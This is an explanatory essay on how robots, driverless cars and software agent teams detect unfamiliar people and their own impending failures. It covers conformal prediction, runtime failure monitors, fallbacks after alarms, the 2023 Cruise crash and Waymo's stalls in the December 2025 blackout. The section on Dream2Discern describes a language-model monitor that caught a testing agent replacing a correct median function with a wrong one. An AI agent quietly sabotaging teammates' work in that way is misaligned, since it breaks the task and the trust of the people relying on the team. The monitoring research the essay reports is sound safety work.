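Conformal prediction needs only a way of forecasting and a record of its errors, whereas confidence-aware prediction requires a model of what people want. Suppose a robot has predicted people's positions 99 times, measured each error, and taken the 90th smallest as its margin. If the next error comes from the same mix of people and situations as the first 99, it has a 90% chance of being within that margin.

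The 90% applies to all occupants together, not to each kind of occupant. If 1% of the people are on scooters and the rest are pedestrians, a margin that covers 91% of pedestrians and no scooter riders still covers 90% of people overall.

Adaptive versions change the margin *q* as new errors arrive:

*q* ← *q* + *γ*(*m* − *α*),

where *m* is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 if it didn't, *α* is the target miss rate and *γ* sets the speed of adjustment. With *α* = 0.1 and *γ* = 0.1 m (an invented value), each miss adds 9 cm and each success takes off 1 cm. Suppose the margin is 30 cm and a new kind of occupant causes errors of 80 cm. The robot then has to miss six times before the margin is wide enough. If it forecasts two seconds ahead, it must also wait two seconds to learn whether each forecast was wrong.

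Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, measured this lag in a simulated crowd of 20 people. During training, people moved at up to about 1.2 metres per second. In one test, 11 or 12 of the 20 crossed the robot's route at about 1.8 metres per second. The table shows how often people were inside the area predicted a quarter of a second earlier, against a target of 90%. One method drew circles around the predicted positions, and the other drew ellipses that could stretch in the direction of the largest errors.

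| Time into the run | Coverage, circles | Average area, circles | Coverage, ellipses | Average area, ellipses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s | 88% | 0.10 m² | 88% | 0.09 m² |
| 10 s | 52% | 1.07 m² | 74% | 0.56 m² |
| 20 s | 91% | 2.06 m² | 90% | 0.45 m² |

After ten seconds, the circles missed nearly half the people, although they had grown to ten times their starting size. The figures for 20 seconds probably come from relatively few runs, because the average run was over by then. The robot's margins also had a maximum size, so the usual coverage guarantee did not apply.

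The circles came from *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), whose robot reached its goal in 97% of runs among familiar crowds. When Li and colleagues tested that method, its collision rate rose from 2.7% in familiar crowds to 27% in the crossing crowd. The rate for their own method, which used ellipses, rose from 2.2% to 21%. Ellipses therefore reduced collisions, but by much less than when people walked at the expected speed.

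Margins can also grow too large. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) found that a standard adaptive method repeatedly produced infinite margins when people's behaviour changed. The planner could then find no acceptable route, and the robot reached its goal in only 20% of runs. With two methods that kept the margins finite, the robot always reached its goal, but it came too close to someone in 20% of those runs, compared with 10% with the standard method.

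Guo and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how often people end up outside the margin in the long run. For a target of 10%, the limit after *T* steps is 10% plus an allowance that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/log *T*. If a tuning constant in the formula is 1, the allowance is still about 23 percentage points after 1,000 steps. The limit therefore guarantees little in a short encounter, and people whom the robot fails to track are a separate source of error.

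### Predicting the agent's own failure

An agent can also monitor itself for signs that it is about to fail, without modelling anyone else. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes such a monitor for robots that learned tasks from human demonstrations. Each robot's software can propose many short sequences of movements for the same scene. The monitor combines two signals, each summed over a short period.

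The first signal measures whether the scene is unfamiliar. The team used scenes from successful runs to train one neural network to copy the outputs of another, whose settings were random and fixed. The copy tends to be less accurate in unfamiliar scenes. The second signal measures whether the proposed movements are scattered. The monitor checks whether the proposals form clear clusters, not just how far apart they are, because a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side may propose two very different but equally good routes.

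The team tested the monitor on three simulated tasks and two real ones, including stacking blocks and folding a rope into a pretzel shape. The table compares rules for raising an alarm. The last column covers only the failures that the monitor caught.

| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successful runs wrongly flagged | Average alarm time, as a share of the maximum run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals, sensitive thresholds | 91% | 35% | 30% |
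| Both signals, thresholds with a false-alarm guarantee | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either signal, sensitive thresholds | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The team used conformal prediction to set the guaranteed thresholds, with false-alarm limits of 1% to 10%. The actual false-alarm rate was 16%, probably because the guarantee covers only familiar conditions and the tests also included unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar conditions involved changes to objects, such as larger blocks or a chair in a new position. Nobody walked into the robot's workspace, so the results do not show how well the monitor would react to an unfamiliar person.

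*Dream2Discern* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) predicts failures in teams of software agents. A language model reads the team's record after each new message or action and estimates the chance that the task will fail. During training, the software repeatedly searches for small changes to the model's weights that make its predictions worse, and the model learns to predict correctly despite them.

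The best versions of the monitor classified 91.5% of runs correctly on one benchmark and 90.3% on another, whose test runs involved types of incident absent from training. But to catch 95% of failures, the monitor would also have to flag 32% to 53% of successful runs, depending on the benchmark and the size of the model. If failures were rare, most of its alarms would be false.

Many of the correct predictions also came late. On a measure that gives less credit for later alarms, the best scores were 73% on the first benchmark and 58% on the second. As Römer and colleagues define this measure, a monitor that made no mistakes but raised every alarm at the end of a run would score 50%. If the tested monitor was equally accurate on failures and successes, its scores imply that it typically raised the alarm about 40% of the way through a run on the first benchmark and 70% on the second.

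In one coding task, an agent wrote a correct function for finding a median, but the testing agent replaced it with one that returned the largest value. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, two steps before the test failed. Checking identities would miss this kind of mismatch, since the tester was a legitimate member of the team doing its job badly.

Both monitors predict whether the agent will complete its task, not whether it will hurt anyone. If a robot knocks a person's hand aside and then stacks its blocks correctly, the run counts as a success.

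### How long a car or cobot can wait

The methods need very different amounts of evidence. The figures below come from the examples and tests above, so they show only rough differences and are not a fair comparison.

| Method | Evidence before it reacts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute test | 5 actions in the three-action example, about 20 encounters for the yielding driver | Seconds to weeks |
| Confidence-aware prediction | 1 or 2 surprising actions | 0.5 to 1 s, at one action every half second |
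| Adaptive error margin | 6 misses in the worked example | 1.5 s, at one forecast every quarter of a second |
| Robot failure monitor | A short series of unfamiliar scenes and scattered proposals | About 30% of the maximum run |
| Monitor for software teams | 7 steps in the coding case | As long as the agents take |

For a car, time spent watching comes out of the time available for stopping. The earlier rule for passing a pedestrian at the kerb becomes

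*v*ₘₐₓ = *b* × (*s*/*u* − *ρ* − *d*),

where *d* is the time the monitor needs after the pedestrian starts to move. With braking at 5 m/s², every extra second takes 18 km/h off the safe speed.

A cobot needs more distance instead. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (Faroni, Beschi and Pedrocchi, 2022) gives a version of the separation formula that multiplies the reaction time by the combined speed of the person and the robot. If the person moves at 1.6 metres per second and the robot at 1 metre per second, each second of delay adds 2.6 m to the required separation. The table uses the cobot from the earlier example and a pedestrian who is 3 m from the car's path and walks at 1.6 metres per second.

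| Time spent watching | Highest safe speed for the car | Protective distance for the cobot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 25 km/h | 1.19 m |
| 0.25 s | 20 km/h | 1.84 m |
| 0.5 s | 16 km/h | 2.49 m |
| 1 s | 7 km/h | 3.79 m |
| 1.5 s | None | 5.09 m |

A slow car could therefore wait for one surprising action before responding, but not for six wrong forecasts. A car travelling at 50 km/h has no time to wait once the pedestrian has set off from 3 m away.

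The car does better if the odd behaviour starts earlier. At 50 km/h it needs about 26 m to stop, so if it first detects someone 100 m ahead, it can track them for about five seconds before it has to brake, which is long enough to notice a person weaving along the pavement. None of these methods can give early warning of a person who behaves normally until the last second.

Cobot designers can avoid making a worker's safety depend on a forecast of the worker's movements. *Spatio-Temporal Avoidance of Predicted Occupancy in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Flowers, Faroni and colleagues, 2023) describes planning a robot's route around those predicted movements, with spare time in case the worker is early or late. A separate controller applies speed and separation monitoring regardless of the prediction. If the worker does something unexpected, the robot may lose time, but the monitoring still applies.

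Tests that need many encounters are more useful for a fleet than for a single car. One car might take weeks to meet the same driver twenty times, but thousands of cars could meet twenty delivery robots in a day. If the company pooled the records of those encounters, it could test and correct its model of delivery robots before most of its cars had met one. However, it would first have to find the encounters in its logs, where the robots may be labelled only as "inanimate objects".

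## What agents do after an alarm, and how often it helps

An agent's fallback after an alarm also rests on assumptions about occupants, and the encounter that set off the alarm may break those too.

| Fallback | What it assumes about occupants | Where the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Traffic behind can adjust | A lorry following too closely |
| Stop in place | Nobody needs the space, and nobody is caught in the machine | A fire engine behind the car, or a hand trapped under a robot arm |
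| Pull over | The way to the kerb is clear | A cyclist beside the car, or a person underneath it |
| Ask a human | Everyone nearby can wait for the answer | Hundreds of cars asking at once |
| Hand control to a simpler controller | People stay within the limits it was built for | Someone running at a robot whose stopping distance allows only for walking |

### The minimal risk condition

A driverless car that cannot continue normally usually tries to reach a **minimal risk condition**. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that this is a "stable stopped" condition that reduces the risk of a crash, though not necessarily to the lowest possible level.

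Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-taxi company, ranked its cars' faults in five "degraded states", each with its own fallback. The engineering firm Exponent listed these states in a technical report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

| State | Fault | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor | Carries on for the rest of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under tighter limits if needed, then goes for repair |
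| 3 | Fault that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over to a safe place at the roadside |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Switches to a backup, and slows gradually while steering away from places such as intersections |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The ranking depends on the car's health. None of the five definitions covers who is nearby, so a car in state 5 would stop in its lane whether a taxi or an ambulance was behind it.

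For a cobot, the equivalent is usually a protective stop. The controller that Thumm and colleagues tested always keeps one ready. But an arm that stops while pressing someone's hand against a table may go on pressing. To release the hand, it has to back away or go limp, and backing away is safe only if nobody is behind it.

A software agent can refuse a request, ask its principal or give up some of its permissions, as *SecODD* recommends for the defensive agent that cannot tell a data migration from an attack. Stopping also has risks, because an agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may leave some customers in neither database. Ordinary database software avoids this by undoing unfinished changes, but an agent cannot undo some actions, such as sending an email.

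### A pull-over with a person under the car

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car was crossing an intersection in San Francisco beside a human-driven Nissan. A pedestrian crossing against the signal had stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which began to brake a quarter of a second before hitting her at 18.6 mph.

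Cruise's software then had to choose between staying put and pulling over, and according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the choice depended on who or what else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The woman was so low and so close that the car's laser scanners could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, and recorded a side impact. It chose to pull over, though it would have made an emergency stop if it had recorded a frontal impact.

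| Seconds after contact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0.23 | The left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | The car came to a stop |
| 1.83 | It set off again to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | Traction control reacted because her body was holding the car back |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connected and saw the car already pulling over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation put the car in a degraded state |
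| 8.8 | The car stopped for good, about 20 feet further on |

The software had lost track of what it had hit, but Exponent found that this made no difference, because after a collision the software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. Cruise had no equally cautious default for where that person now was. The car might also have avoided the dragging by staying in its lane, which was already the outermost one, but the map had the edge of that lane wrong.

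A check on the car's own wheels ended the manoeuvre. The check needed no model of pedestrians, and without it the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without finding out what had happened.

Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote staff after any collision. In the Cruise collision, staff connected within five seconds, so a short wait would probably have been enough. Koopman suggests that Cruise's designers may not have required a wait because the company had faced heavy criticism for cars that stopped and blocked traffic.

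### Why a fire engine is different

On 8 July 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, wrote to developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. According to the letter (NHTSA, 2026), cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. NHTSA rejected the idea that such scenes were rare "edge cases" and told developers to make the problem a priority. The letter is good evidence that the problem recurs, but not of how often, because it gives no number of incidents.

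In some incidents a car drove into a fire scene when it should have stopped, and in others a car blocked an ambulance when it should have moved. Making cars more cautious could therefore reduce the first error but increase the second.

A stopped car is safe for most road users because it cannot run into them, and they can wait or go round it. A fire engine needs more room to get past, and the people it is going to help can't wait. To see how much this matters, suppose a car is unsure whether the road ahead is safe. Stopping has a cost *K*, mostly other people's time. Carrying on causes harm *H* if there really is a hazard, which has probability *p*. Carrying on is the better choice when *pH* is less than *K*, or

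*p* < *K*/*H*.

If *H* is 10,000 times *K* (an invented figure), the car should stop unless the probability of a hazard is below 1 in 10,000. If a fire engine is waiting behind the car, making the delay 1,000 times as harmful, the limit rises to 1 in 10. The right action may therefore depend on who is behind the car, even when the view ahead is the same. A car that mistakes the fire engine for an ordinary lorry will use the wrong limit. If the car does carry on, creeping forward a few metres may be enough to open a gap.

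EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported in June that, in response to incidents of this kind, the state would require licences, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of driverless fleets. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes proposed federal standards that would, "on paper", keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews. A response plan can help a crew move a stuck car sooner, but the car still has to recognise a fire engine to get out of the way by itself.

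### The December 2025 power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco, including traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many cars asked for confirmation at about the same time that requests backed up, and some cars waited in the road for a reply.

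*SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. That is about one long stop for every four or five dark signals crossed, although some of the stops may have happened away from dark signals. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but fewer cars may have stalled because one car could stop several times.

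According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. One was the substation fire that caused the blackout, which in turn had stranded the car blocking the crew.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one agent for every 43 cars, which may be enough when requests are rare and unrelated, but a power cut makes many cars send the same request at once.

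Suppose *N* cars each drive for *D* minutes between questions, and *c* human agents each need *S* minutes per question. Working flat out, the agents answer *c*/*S* questions a minute, so each car gets one answer every *NS*/*c* minutes. Once the agents can no longer keep up, each car is therefore stopped for

*NS*/*c* − *D* minutes per question.

The table assumes 1,000 cars in the blacked-out area, 70 agents and one minute per question. Only the 70 is a real figure.

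| Driving time between questions | Time stopped per question | Share of time stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 1 minute | 2% |
| 15 minutes | 1 minute | 6% |
| 10 minutes | 4 minutes | 30% |
| 3 minutes | 11 minutes | 79% |

The agents can keep up until each car sends a question about every 13 minutes. If questions come more often than that, waiting times rise quickly. Even with twice as many agents, the cars in the last row would be stopped 58% of the time. The example also understates the load on the real agents, who had other cities to serve.

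Clearing the stopped cars was a separate problem. Only Waymo's US-based Event Response Team can move a stopped car remotely, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Half of the remote assistance staff work overseas, so probably no more than 35 of the 70 people on duty could do this. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Someone then has to work out which car must move first, which is hard if remote staff deal with each car separately.

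Emergency crews also had trouble reaching Waymo. Dispatchers made 31 calls to its hotline for first responders, according to the city's emergency chief in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The mayor ended up texting Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

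Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Each car behaved reasonably on its own. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its service, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Afterwards it began sending its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This moves the cars up towards the first row of the table, but it also means that a human checks fewer of the crossings.

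A fix for power cuts may do little for other kinds of crowding. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco. Some ran out of battery power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). The mayor then asked California for statewide standards covering major events as well as emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

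### When the remote human is wrong

Remote assistance is often the last chance to notice an unfamiliar occupant, because a person can recognise things the software has no label for. But the person sees only what the cameras send and usually answers only the question the car's software generates. They can also make mistakes. In Austin, a remote assistant wrongly answered "No" to a question about a school bus.

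Companies say that their cars can reject bad advice. The difficulty is that a car asks because its software is unsure, which leaves it little basis for overruling the answer. Suppose the software is 90% sure that a road is closed, and remote assistants are right 95% of the time. If an assistant replies that the road is open, the probability that it is closed is still

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 32%.

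A car that acted on this answer alone would be wrong almost one time in three. If a second assistant independently gave the same answer, the chance of error would fall to about 2%. But two assistants looking at the same blurred image may make the same mistake, and asking twice doubles the workload in a power cut.

Transmission delay is probably a smaller problem. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of 0.15 seconds for its American centres and 0.25 seconds for those abroad. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on answers from seven companies, gives a worst case of half a second for May Mobility. A stationary car can usually wait that long. If the connection is lost or too slow, several of the companies' cars typically pull off the road, which again assumes that they can do so safely without help.

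All seven companies refused to tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) how often remote staff intervene, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of their answers are wrong. In its letter asking NHTSA to investigate, the office accepts that remote assistance may still be "an important redundancy mechanism".

### Matching the manoeuvre to the risk

A car that detects trouble early has more fallbacks to choose from. *Operational Design Domain Exit Detection and Risk Assessment for Roadworks Scenarios* (Subramanian, Sajikumar and Büker, 2026) proposes a way to detect roadworks outside a car's operational design domain and estimate how dangerous they are, which is meant to help the car choose a suitable manoeuvre. Roadworks are a weakness for self-driving cars. Waymo's removal from California's freeways followed encounters with roadworks on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered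 to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

The method uses a camera and a neural network trained to recognise objects found at roadworks. For each image, the software calculates the distance to the nearest such object and the probability that there are roadworks, giving more weight to objects that fill more of the picture. It combines the two into a risk score that also accounts for workers and moving work vehicles. Someone standing behind a row of cones can therefore change which manoeuvre the vehicle makes.

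The software smooths all three figures over time with a moving average, so that one mistaken detection does not trigger a stop. A typical version is

new average = 0.2 × latest value + 0.8 × old average,

where the weights are invented. If a false detection lasts for a single image, the average rises only to 0.2. If the roadworks are real and the latest value jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the average needs 11 images to pass 0.9. At ten images a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 15 m in that time. This hardly matters on a long straight road, but it could matter a great deal just after a bend.

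Subramanian and colleagues tested the method on roadworks on a straight road and roadworks just after a turn. They report that it detected the roadworks in advance and produced risk profiles that people could interpret. The evaluation was qualitative and covered only these two scenarios, so it does not show how often the method would miss roadworks or raise a false alarm. The step that turns a risk score into a choice of manoeuvre has also not yet been built into a full monitoring system.

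### Frequent stops and rare bold errors

Cruise estimated that the fault in its cars could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles when the crash happened. If the true interval were 100 million miles, the chance of such a crash by then would have been only about 5%, so the shorter interval seems more plausible. Cruise's update would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

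An error that is rare in a small fleet can be frequent in a larger one. Waymo's cars were driving more than four million miles a week in February 2026. A fleet driving that many miles with the fault Cruise's cars had would have such a collision every 2.5 to 25 weeks.

At least three of the nearly 1,600 long stops in San Francisco on a single day hindered emergency services, or about 1 in 500. This rate shouldn't be applied to ordinary days, when fewer fire engines are out and traffic can get around a stopped car more easily. It also can't be compared directly with Cruise's figure, which is a rate per mile rather than per stop. To judge how often fallbacks help, we would need to know how many stops prevented a collision, which neither company reports in these accounts. Published figures therefore make fallbacks look worse than they are, since a stop that saves a pedestrian may be recorded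 only as a short delay.

Even so, collisions and dark signals call for different rules. Suppose a fleet driving four million miles a week hits something once every 50,000 miles (an invented rate), and each car then stays put for two minutes while a person checks the cameras. That makes 80 stops a week and less than three hours of blocked road in total, whereas the San Francisco stops added up to at least 53 hours in one day. Waiting after every collision therefore causes little delay, and it guards against an injury like the one in the Cruise crash. Cars that wait for permission at every dark signal can block roads for much longer, even though drivers already have a simple rule for crossing without it.
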